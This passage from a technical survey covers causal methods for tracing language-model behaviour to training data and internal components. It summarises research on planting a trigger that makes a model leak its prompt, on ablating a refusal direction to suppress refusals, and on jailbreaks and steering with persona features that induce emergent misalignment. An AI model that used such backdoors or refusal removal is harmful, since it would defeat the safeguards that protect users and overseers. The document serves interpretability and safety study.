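Developers often use a fixed cutoff to decide what to include, which creates another natural comparison. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies the cutoff that determines a model's vocabulary of tokens. A common procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, such as 32,000. The model reads "hello" as one token if it is in the vocabulary, and otherwise may read it as "he" and "llo".

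Strings on the list are more common than those that missed it, so comparing the two whole groups would be misleading. But the string ranked 31,990th is probably very similar to the one ranked 32,010th. A regression discontinuity design uses this similarity. Researchers fit a trend to the outcome across the ranks near the cutoff and measure any jump at the cutoff. They have to assume continuity, meaning that the outcome would have changed smoothly there without the difference in treatment.

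In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability of a string was about −7.7 on the included side of the cutoff and −10.6 on the excluded side. This jump of 2.88 means that being a single token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, which made a string about 2.7 times as probable. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings in the comparison but was stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

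Strictly, the result applies only to strings near the cutoff. The method also requires the ranking of strings that just missed the list. Developers usually don't publish this ranking, even for open models, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models.

Safety filters may create similar cutoffs. Suppose a developer discards every web page that a classifier scores above 0.8 for toxicity. An investigator could test whether the finished model reproduces pages that scored 0.79 more readily than pages that scored 0.81. The investigator would need the scores and the discarded pages, and would learn little about pages that scored 0.99.

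### Planting experiments before training

A developer can plan the comparisons before training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) conducted ten experiments within a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of the run's 210 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent. The control was the original OLMo 2 model, which trained on the same data in the same order without the experiments.

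In one experiment, the researchers planted text that included answers to questions from standard tests. Answers repeated 4 times raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and answers repeated 144 times raised it by 19. In another, they planted examples that taught the model to repeat its own prompt when a trigger string appeared. The finished model leaked a much larger share of its prompts with the trigger than without it. In a third, they added facts about invented people and places, and every 1,000 steps an algorithm adjusted how often these facts appeared. At the end of training, the model answered 25 percent of questions about them correctly.

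Experiments that plant examples in the training data mainly give evidence about whether those examples are sufficient to cause a behaviour. The trigger examples were enough to create the leak in this model, but that does not show how much harm came from the text already in the corpus.

The ten results are only valid if the experiments did not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiment i independent if its outcome Yᵢ has the same distribution whether it is the only experiment in the run or shares the run with any set T of the others:

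Yᵢ(i alone) ~ Yᵢ(i together with T), for every i and every T

Before the full run, they tested whether the experiments were independent. They trained a checkpoint for a few more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1 percent of the batches, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each of the other experiments and finally planted all the data together. If one experiment's data changed another's outcome, the two were not independent.

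To check that the test could detect dependence, the researchers applied it to standard language-model benchmarks, which they expected to be related. Training on answers from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any planted experiment on another, although the method was unsuitable for one of the ten.

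The test runs were short and started from one checkpoint, so they could have missed interactions that take longer to develop. Five of the experiments reproduced the main findings of earlier studies that had used separate runs, which is more reassuring. The experiments hardly changed the model overall. It answered 55.15 percent of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.51 percent for the control. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that the approach is less suitable for experiments that change a lot of the data or target similar behaviours. Bad medical advice and bad career advice would be a poor combination in the same run, because either can make a model misbehave in general.

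### Restarting from a checkpoint

Planting requires a developer to know the question in advance. An investigator with the right records can test a question later by returning to a checkpoint and repeating part of the run with altered documents. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo 2 models of about one and seven billion parameters. The method required the checkpoint's parameters, the optimiser's internal state, the training settings and the exact order of the data.

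One study selected facts that the model had first learned in a particular stretch of training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both terms of a fact (0.5 to 4.7 percent of the total), then trained the small model for another 500 steps and the large one for another 150. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The documents containing both terms were therefore not necessary for most of the learning in that stretch.

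When every document that mentioned either term was replaced, the model failed to learn the facts. This changed between 17 and 44 percent of the documents, which might have damaged the model in general, but accuracy on other facts barely changed. To test sufficiency, documents containing both terms were moved to an earlier stretch of training. The model then learned many of the facts early, but not all.

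For facts that two terms cannot capture, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by the words they shared with questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and replaced the top-ranked documents for each question. The large model's accuracy on the questions it had just learned fell from 84.8 to 46.8 percent. PN for the replaced documents, given a correct answer, is therefore at least 0.45. The same calculation would apply to harmful answers, such as instructions for making a poison.

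Restarting takes much less compute than a full second run if the investigator stops soon afterwards, but it then measures only the short-term effect. To find out how the finished model would have differed, the investigator has to continue to the end of training.

### A passage learned and then lost

The difference between a short-term and a final effect can be large. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters from scratch. The 32 runs combined eight random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, with four conditions:

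- a passage of 194 tokens about Jimmie Nicol, a real person whose name appears four times in the training data
- a similar passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington
- a passage of the same length made of random keyboard characters
- no added passage

The passage appeared once, in one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. Until then, the four models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical, which Speck and Shepard confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of their parameters. After that step, the models again trained on the same data in the same order.

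The experiment measured what a model had learned from its passage by comparing it with the same-seed model that had seen the other readable passage. The table gives the first model's advantage in predicting its own passage, in nats (units of natural logarithm). The last column gives the smallest final difference that the experiment would have detected 80 percent of the time.

| Passage | Advantage 50 steps later | Advantage at the end | Smallest detectable at the end |
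|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.025 |
| Real person | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.079 |

The early advantage appeared with all eight seeds for both passages, but neither final difference was statistically significant. For the invented person, the experiment would probably have detected the effect if it had persisted at full strength, so the effect probably shrank or disappeared. The final test for the real person was too insensitive to show whether the effect had shrunk. Speck and Shepard chose these measurements after seeing other results, and tested only one model size and one early insertion point. The fading is still consistent with the Pythia results, in which the effects of early batches often disappeared.

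A change in the parameters can outlast the change in behaviour. By the end of training, the distance between a model that had received an inserted passage and the same model trained without it was 44 percent of the distance between two models with different seeds. This distance was almost the same for all three passages, including the random characters. An investigator who used this distance to measure responsibility would have blamed one early passage for a large change in the model, even though most of that change was unrelated to the passage's content.

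### The same seed or many seeds

Like the estimates of a skipped stage, each matched pair of GPT-2 models concerns a single run. It shows what would have happened to that model, with the same seed, if one sequence had been different. If both models in a pair share every random choice, an investigator can observe the outcome of the same run with and without the component, which is impossible with separate runs. Suppose five of ten seeds produce harmful models with a dataset, and four of those five produce harmless models without it. PN for those five models is then exactly 4/5, with no need for bounds.

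This precision depends on repeating everything exactly, which is difficult at scale. Speck and Shepard managed this with their small models on two machines. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same data, probably because tiny numerical differences arise when many processors share the work, so they repeated each condition three or five times and averaged the results.

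Comparing perfectly matched runs can still mislead if almost any disturbance would have changed the outcome. At the end of Speck and Shepard's runs, some models differed from their unmodified counterparts by 0.052 nats on a passage that neither had seen. The shared context around the inserted passage, or the disturbance itself, had probably changed the course of training. Replacing the suspect text with several harmless alternatives would help to separate the effect of its content from the effect of making any change at all.

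In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They ask how that distribution would change if the developer removed a training example. They can measure the change as a difference in the average or the spread, or as the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far one would have to shift to match the other.

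In a simple curve-fitting demonstration, removing one example shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different example shifted the average only modestly but made predictions differ much more between models. A method that estimates only average effects would have missed this increase in variation.

The same could happen with harm. Suppose every model trained without a certain dataset gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time. When the dataset is included, nine models in ten never give harmful answers, and the tenth gives them half the time. The average is still 5 percent, so the dataset appears to have no effect. But if a developer released the tenth model, PN for one of its harmful answers would be at least 0.9.

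### When treating one text changes the others

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines four ways such designs can go wrong: an estimate may have too little data behind it (statistical validity), not reflect a real causal effect (internal validity), not apply to the model of interest (external validity) or not measure the intended thing (construct validity). Its co-authors include Bordt and Pawelczyk, who use these methods themselves.

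Comparisons within one run usually have plenty of data, since a run contains millions of texts. Their main problem is internal validity. The designs assume no interference, meaning that treating one text does not affect the outcome for another. But every text changes the same parameters, which the model uses for all the others. König and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to this problem.

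In the invented example, the held-out texts improved by 0.2. Suppose half of that came from the batch, because the model learned something from it about texts in general. Without the batch, the held-out texts would have improved by only 0.1, and under parallel trends so would the texts in the batch. The true effect on the batch texts is therefore 0.5, not the estimated 0.4. Spillover makes the treatment look weaker than it is when it helps the untreated group, and stronger when it hurts that group.

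Randomly choosing which texts to train on makes the included and excluded texts alike, but it doesn't stop spillover. Bordt and Pawelczyk's dependence test checks directly for spillover between experiments, but not between texts within an experiment.

Researchers who cannot afford to repeat pretraining often fine-tune the finished model on the text in question, sometimes several times over. According to König and colleagues, this tends to exaggerate how much private text a model would retain from a single early exposure. Late, repeated training is a different treatment from the one the original model received. The same concern applies to the safety data that Anthropic added late to Claude Sonnet 4.

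### Why broad harm has no untreated group

These designs suit the study of memorisation because each text has its own outcome. An investigator can check whether the model reproduces one person's address without considering anyone else's. A backdoor with its own trigger, or a false claim that appears in only a few documents, can also be checked separately. The designs are less suited to behaviour such as threatening to blackmail an executive, which is not the outcome of any particular document.

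Broad misbehaviour can also spread to the held-out topics an investigator would use as a control. Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations containing reckless medical advice, each on a different topic, and trains a model on a random half. The developer then asks the model about all 10,000 topics, and 30 percent of its answers are harmful in each half. Comparing the halves gives an estimated effect of zero. But if a model trained on none of the conversations gives harmful answers only 2 percent of the time, the conversations raised the rate by 28 percentage points, and their probability of necessity (PN) as a group is at least 0.93.

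The comparison within the run correctly shows that training on a given topic made no extra difference to answers on that topic, but it misses the effect that reached every topic at once. Emergent misalignment is a real example of an effect that spreads across topics. OpenAI's comparison of goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt had the same weakness as the comparison within the run.

Finding the cause of a broad behaviour therefore requires comparing whole models, some trained with the suspect component and some without it. The models can come from separate runs or from branches of a shared checkpoint.

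### What to randomise and record

Choices made before training largely determine what anyone can later find out about a large model's behaviour. The table lists some likely questions and the preparation each requires.

| Later question | What to randomise | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Did training on a text make the model reproduce it? | Which small share of documents from each source to withhold | The withheld documents, the data order and regular checkpoints |
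| Did removing a document at a filter's cutoff affect whether the model reproduces it? | Nothing, if the cutoff was fixed in advance | The filter's scores and the documents just past the cutoff |
| Was a group of documents necessary for something the model learned? | The order of the documents | Checkpoints with optimiser states, the exact data, seeds and software settings |
| Did a dataset or reward cause a broad behaviour? | Which branches receive it | The checkpoint from before it began, the model's outputs and the rewards they earned |

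Withholding documents at random is probably the least expensive of these measures. It would have prevented the problem Lesci and colleagues had with duplicates that were present in only one group. Withholding even one document in a thousand from a web-scale dataset would leave a large comparison group. The developer has to withhold every copy of a document, or the model will train on it anyway.

Full checkpoints are larger than the ones developers usually publish. Adam stores two running values for each parameter, so saving its state roughly triples the size. A developer can use less storage by saving full checkpoints only before major changes, such as a new reward or data source. Notes on why the team made each change would also help an investigator adjust for confounding.

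Branches take more compute, because each has to go through the rest of training before anyone can compare the finished models. Developers also need several branches on each side of the comparison to distinguish the component's effect from chance. This may be practical for a short final stage of preference training. If the suspect text was in early pretraining, each branch takes almost as much compute as training the model again, so developers would have to use smaller models and argue that the result carries over to the full-size one.

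## Refusal and persona directions: testing internal components

An investigator can change one part of a trained network and rerun the same prompt, which takes far less computing time than training another model. If nothing else differs between the two runs, including the random draws that select each token, the change caused any difference in the answer. Such an experiment may show that an internal component produced a harmful answer without showing which part of training gave the component its role.

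### Directions, steering and ablation

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. This list can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. Researchers have found directions that correspond roughly to traits of the output, such as sarcasm or refusal. When an activation lies further along one of these directions, the output tends to show more of the trait.

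Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

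Researchers test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour by adding it where the behaviour is absent, and whether it is necessary by ablating it where the behaviour is present. They also test necessity by steering with a negative α, but this can push the activation past where it would have been without the direction, and so exaggerate the direction's effect. Switching the labels of OLMo 2's preference pairs has a similar problem.

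### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests in open chat models, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They called the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The removal result supports necessity, and the addition result supports sufficiency. When the outcome of interest is a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the removal result shows that the direction's absence is sufficient for harm, and the addition result supports the claim that its absence is necessary.

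Later work disputes the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found cones, continuous ranges of directions that all strengthen refusal, of up to five dimensions in every model tested. If many directions can control refusal, controlling it with one of them does not show that the model normally relies on that direction.

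Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions, and questions that needed abilities the model lacks. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusals to at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and 93 percent of harmless ones. The test set was built so that the model refused 50 percent of each without steering. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or said it was confused.

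This makes steering a poor way to explain a particular harmful answer. If a strong enough push makes a model refuse almost everything, it would have turned almost any harmful answer into a refusal. The absence of the push therefore has a probability of necessity (PN) close to 1 for almost every harmful answer, and explains a particular answer about as well as the presence of oxygen explains a particular fire.

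Removing a direction revealed differences between kinds of refusal that steering had not shown. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that were incomplete, unsupported or otherwise unanswerable for non-safety reasons. The direction was therefore necessary for most safety refusals but for only some of the others. Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus specialised features for particular kinds.

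Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, experiments from 2025 found a separate direction for each. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. An investigator who looked only at the refusal direction could not tell this from a failure to recognise the harm.

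### Three claims about a component

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to separate three claims, one for each of Pearl's levels:

- Refusal can be read from a component, because its activations predict whether the model will refuse. This is an association.
- Changing the component changes how often the model refuses, on average over a set of prompts. This is the effect of an intervention.
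- On one particular prompt that led to a harmful answer, changing the component would have produced a refusal. This is a counterfactual.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They acknowledge that this figure depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

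They apply the same reasoning to activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it would have on another input. If patching a component changes the model's behaviour, that component is sufficient to shift the behaviour. This doesn't show that it is "the" mechanism, as researchers often call it, because other components might also have been sufficient and the model might have behaved the same way without this one.

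How strong this argument is depends on what "necessary" means. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Ablation tests this, but patching a component in does not, and by this standard the 2024 refusal experiments were evidence of necessity. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a component is necessary only if ablating it would have changed the output for a specific input. An average over many prompts cannot establish that.

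An average can still put a lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN). An investigator who controls the random draws can also observe both outcomes for each prompt, by running it with the component intact and again with it replaced. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for this narrow case, because the network's code contains the equations that Pearl's method needs. The investigator still has to decide what to replace the component with and what to hold fixed.

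Some papers imply an even stronger claim, that nothing else in the network could produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, uniqueness, and no test of a single component can establish it.

### Directions that detect a behaviour without controlling it

Developers can monitor a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a trait by measuring how far an activation lies along a direction. Researchers often validate the direction by steering with it. A small set of independent experiments in 2026 also tested whether the direction was necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour became less common. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families.

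Nearly all of the directions detected the behaviour well and could steer it, but removing them did not always reduce it. In Gemma 2, removing one refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a second version, corrected for other differences between the prompts, lowered it by 17 points. Of the 22 combinations tested, 17 had a direction that passed the check.

A direction can fail this way if it mixes the cause of a behaviour with something that only accompanies it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a model flatters the user whenever the first is above 0.5. The second depends on whether the prompt is longer or shorter than average, and does not affect flattery. In the investigator's examples, flattering answers follow long prompts, with activations of (2, 3), and neutral answers follow short ones, with activations of (0, −3). The direction from the neutral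 group to the flattering group is (1, 3), scaled to length 1.

This direction separates the two groups perfectly. Adding twice the direction to a neutral case raises its first number to 0.63, so the model starts to flatter. Subtracting five times the direction from a flattering case lowers its first number to 0.42, so the model stops. But ablation mostly removes information about prompt length. It turns both activations into (0.9, −0.3), so the model flatters in both cases, including the neutral one where it previously did not.

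A direction could fail the check even if the model uses it, because other parts of the network may rebuild the signal after its removal. The experiments also covered only two behaviours. Even so, detection and steering together are weak evidence that a direction caused an output.

### Persona features

Researchers have used steering to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features have a recognisable meaning.

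Wang and colleagues selected, from 2.1 million features, the 1,000 whose activation rose most when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, and steered the model with each one. A "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because those characters are more likely to give such advice.

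The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. But the feature rose noticeably even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, though those models still scored zero for misalignment. A small rise was therefore a useful warning but not enough to cause measurable harm.

The toxic persona did not account for all of the misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with it led the model to recommend illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of misbehaviour as fine-tuning, so several features probably contributed.

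*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. It compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. For each model, the table gives the highest rate of misaligned responses produced by fine-tuning and the highest rate produced by steering an aligned version with one feature. The steering results include only cases where at most 10 percent of responses were incoherent.

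| Model | After fine-tuning on bad advice (%) | Steering with one feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7 | 16.3 |

The aligned models almost never gave misaligned responses, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) for the steering in Gemma 3 is about 0.62. Features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted almost never induced misalignment, so general disruption of the network does not explain the result. But only about a fifth of the 126 features that looked relevant could induce misalignment.

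Subtracting the features that best induced misalignment was not always the best way to suppress it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest inducing feature failed to restore good behaviour across the three subjects. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, cut misalignment to about 1 percent. An investigator who tested only whether features could induce misalignment would have picked the wrong one to explain the fine-tuned model.

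Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. Adding one that Vetter and colleagues label "polite uncertainty markers" lowered Gemma 2's misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. This gives a PN of at least 0.95 for the absence of that much added politeness. The result doesn't show that a loss of politeness caused the misalignment, because the amount added may have been much greater than the amount that fine-tuning removed.

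Researchers have also identified persona directions without a sparse autoencoder, as Vetter and colleagues note. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's work on monitoring and controlling character traits, is one example. Kowal and colleagues used a direction of this kind, for the trait "evil", when they ranked training examples.

### From training to a direction to an output

If bad advice strengthens a persona feature and that feature produces harmful answers, the feature is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Evidence for each link separately does not establish the whole causal chain, as another experiment by Vetter and colleagues illustrates. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature raised its activation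 in 21 of 23 cases, and steering had already shown that these features could produce misalignment. But fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up into questions and answers.

When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned responses 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent when the source documents were random. PN for the chosen content is thus at least 0.62. The human-written versions may have failed because they were unlike an assistant's answers, or because they raised the features too little. The search also does not show that such documents created the features, since nobody repeated pretraining without them.

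Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, divide the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that does not. Let M1 be the direction's activation in a model trained with the suspect component and M0 its activation in a model trained without it. Y(0, M1) is the outcome when the investigator runs the model trained without the component but sets the direction to M1. Then:

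- Indirect PNS = P(Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1, Y(0, M1) = 1). Training makes the difference, and the change in the direction alone would have been enough to produce the harm.
- Direct PNS = P(Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1, Y(0, M1) = 0). Training makes the difference, but the change in the direction alone would not have been enough.

The two parts always add up to the total PNS, but the name "direct" can be misleading, because the direct part includes harm that needed the direction together with something else. Suppose 100 prompts get a harmful answer from the model trained with the component but not from the model trained without it. An investigator sets the direction to M1 in the model trained without the component and, in a separate test, sets it to M0 in the model trained with it. The table gives invented results.

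| | M1 produces harm in the model without the component | M1 does not produce harm there |
|---|---|---|
| M0 prevents harm in the model with the component | 50 | 30 |
| M0 does not prevent harm there | 10 | 10 |

The indirect part is 60 percent of the total and the direct part 40 percent. But setting the direction back to its value in M0 would have prevented the harm on 80 prompts, including 30 of the 40 that count as direct. An investigator should therefore run the test in both models and report both figures.

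*Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) extends the definition to two intermediate steps, or mediators, where the first, M, can affect the second, N. For a model that stops refusing dangerous requests, M might be its recognition of harm and N the strength of its refusal direction. For cases where training makes the difference, the investigator starts with the model trained without the component, sets M to its value in the model trained with it, and lets N respond. A second test then assigns each case to one of four paths.

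| Path from training to output | Result of changing M | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Through M only | Harm | Harm remains when N is held at its original value |
| Through M and then N | Harm | Harm disappears when N is held at its original value |
| Through N only | No harm | Harm appears when N also gets its value from the other model |
| Through neither | No harm | No harm even then |

The probabilities of the four paths add up to the total PNS. Restricting the calculation to cases where the component was present and the harm occurred gives the corresponding parts of PN.

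With patients, nobody can observe what would happen if a treatment were absent but a mediator behaved as though it were present. Kawakami and Tian therefore rely on assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured confounds the variables and that the outcomes are monotonic. With models, an investigator can set the mediator directly. Estimating the links requires four comparisons:

1. For the total effect of training, train several models with the component and several without it, and compare their harm rates.
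2. For the link from training to the direction, record the direction's activation in both groups on the same prompts.
3. To test whether the change in the direction is sufficient, set it to M1 in the models trained without the component.
4. To test whether the change is necessary, set it to M0 in the models trained with the component.

The last two also need controls with random directions. The persona experiments made the first two comparisons and came close to the others, but both groups of researchers steered at whatever strength had the greatest effect while keeping the model coherent. In Gemma 3, this caused more misalignment than fine-tuning had. Such experiments show what a feature can do, but estimating how much of fine-tuning's effect passed through it would require steering at the strength that fine-tuning gave it.

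### When training changes what a feature does

Vetter and colleagues found that the size of a feature's rise in activation during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause. The simpler method of measuring features before and after training, and attributing new misbehaviour to those whose activation rose, is therefore unreliable even when the fine-tuning is brief.

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analysed the model's overly aggressive actions and reported that "the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training". This made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to particular features becoming more or less active.

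Suppose a feature raises the rate of harmful actions in proportion to its activation. Before post-training, its activation is 4 and each unit adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 8. Afterwards, its activation is 3 and each unit adds 5 points, for a total of 15. The feature's contribution has nearly doubled, but comparing only its activations would suggest that it had become less important.

The split of the 7-point rise also depends on which change is counted first. If the activation changes first, its fall accounts for −2 points and the stronger effect for +9. If the effect changes first, the fall in activation accounts for −5 points and the stronger effect for +12.

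The mediation test does not remove the difficulty. Giving the earlier model the later activation of 3 would lower the feature's contribution from 8 points to 6, so the test would attribute none of the increase in harm to the change in activation. That is correct, because the increase came from changes in how the rest of the network responds to the feature. But the feature still matters, since removing it from the finished model would eliminate all 15 points.

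Steering and ablating the feature at several checkpoints would show whether its effect had changed. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning, and expected the representations to stay much the same. That expectation needs to be tested separately for months of post-training, which is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints.

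## Causal abstraction: testing a hypothesis about the model's algorithm

Steering and ablation can show that a component affects an answer, but not what the component computes or how it interacts with other components. If a model refuses a harmful request but complies when the user adds a word limit, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Causal abstraction can test such explanations. An investigator writes a simple algorithm for the behaviour, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

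### When an algorithm describes a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we have its parameters and the arithmetic that uses them. But nobody can understand billions of numbers, so the goal is to find a second causal model that has only a few variables and is still faithful to the network.

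Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition for faithfulness as an equation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two sides are always equal.

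Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Each trial shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm has two intermediate variables, B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second does), and answers yes when B1 equals B2. In a small hand-built network, two units correspond to B1. One computes how far the first input exceeds the second, and the other how far the second exceeds the first. Both replace negative results with zero. The two units are equal only when the inputs match, so the map for B1 checks whether the units are equal.

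Correct answers alone would not show that a network uses this algorithm, because a network that had memorised the answer to every combination of objects would also answer correctly without computing B1.

### Exchanging values between two runs

The usual test is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The investigator runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with one part of the network set to the value it had in the source run. Because this value comes from a real run, the investigator doesn't have to guess which numbers represent "true" or "false".

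In the matching task, suppose the first pair matches in the base input and the second does not, so the answer is no. The first pair does not match in the source input, so moving B1 from the source to the base makes both variables false, and the algorithm answers yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes when the investigator exchanges the two units, the result supports the proposal.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It needs a baseline, because many exchanges leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. If 80 percent of them do, exchanging a component that has no effect on the network's answer would score 0.80 in a network that performs the task perfectly. Reporting the score separately for exchanges that change the algorithm's answer avoids this problem.

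### Distributed alignment search

Training rarely gives each variable its own units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no set of units in a trained network matched the algorithm for the pairs task, but that researchers found a match after rotating the activations. Rotating them means describing the same points with a different set of axes.

An activation of two numbers shows why this helps. Suppose their sum is the variable of interest and their difference has some unrelated use. The base activation is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source activation is (1, 5), with sum 6. Exchanging only the sum gives (4, 2), which has sum 6 and still has difference 2. Exchanging individual units could not produce this result, because each number would have to come from the base or the source activation, and neither contains a 4 or a 2.

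Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. The investigator chooses a layer, a position in the text and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that should follow each exchange.
3. A matrix R rotates both activations. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse of R rotates the result back.
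4. The rest of the network runs on the altered activation. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, without changing the network's own parameters.
5. The investigator measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The fourth step is risky because it trains R to produce the agreement the investigator hopes to find. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, R has about 16.8 million entries, which is enough to fit some patterns that arise by chance.

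### How Alpaca compared prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were among the first to apply this search to a general-purpose language model, Alpaca. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by training the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to follow instructions. The paper's version of the search, Boundless DAS, also learns the number of dimensions, which avoids a separate search for each possible k. Alpaca is far weaker than current models, but the study is still a clear example of the method.

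The researchers prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. All amounts were below 10 dollars. They used only ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Within those limits, it was right 85 percent of the time.

They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first has one true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The second adds another for whether the price is below the upper bound. The third finds the midpoint of the range, then checks whether the price's distance from it is at most half the range's width. The fourth treats the range as a single variable.

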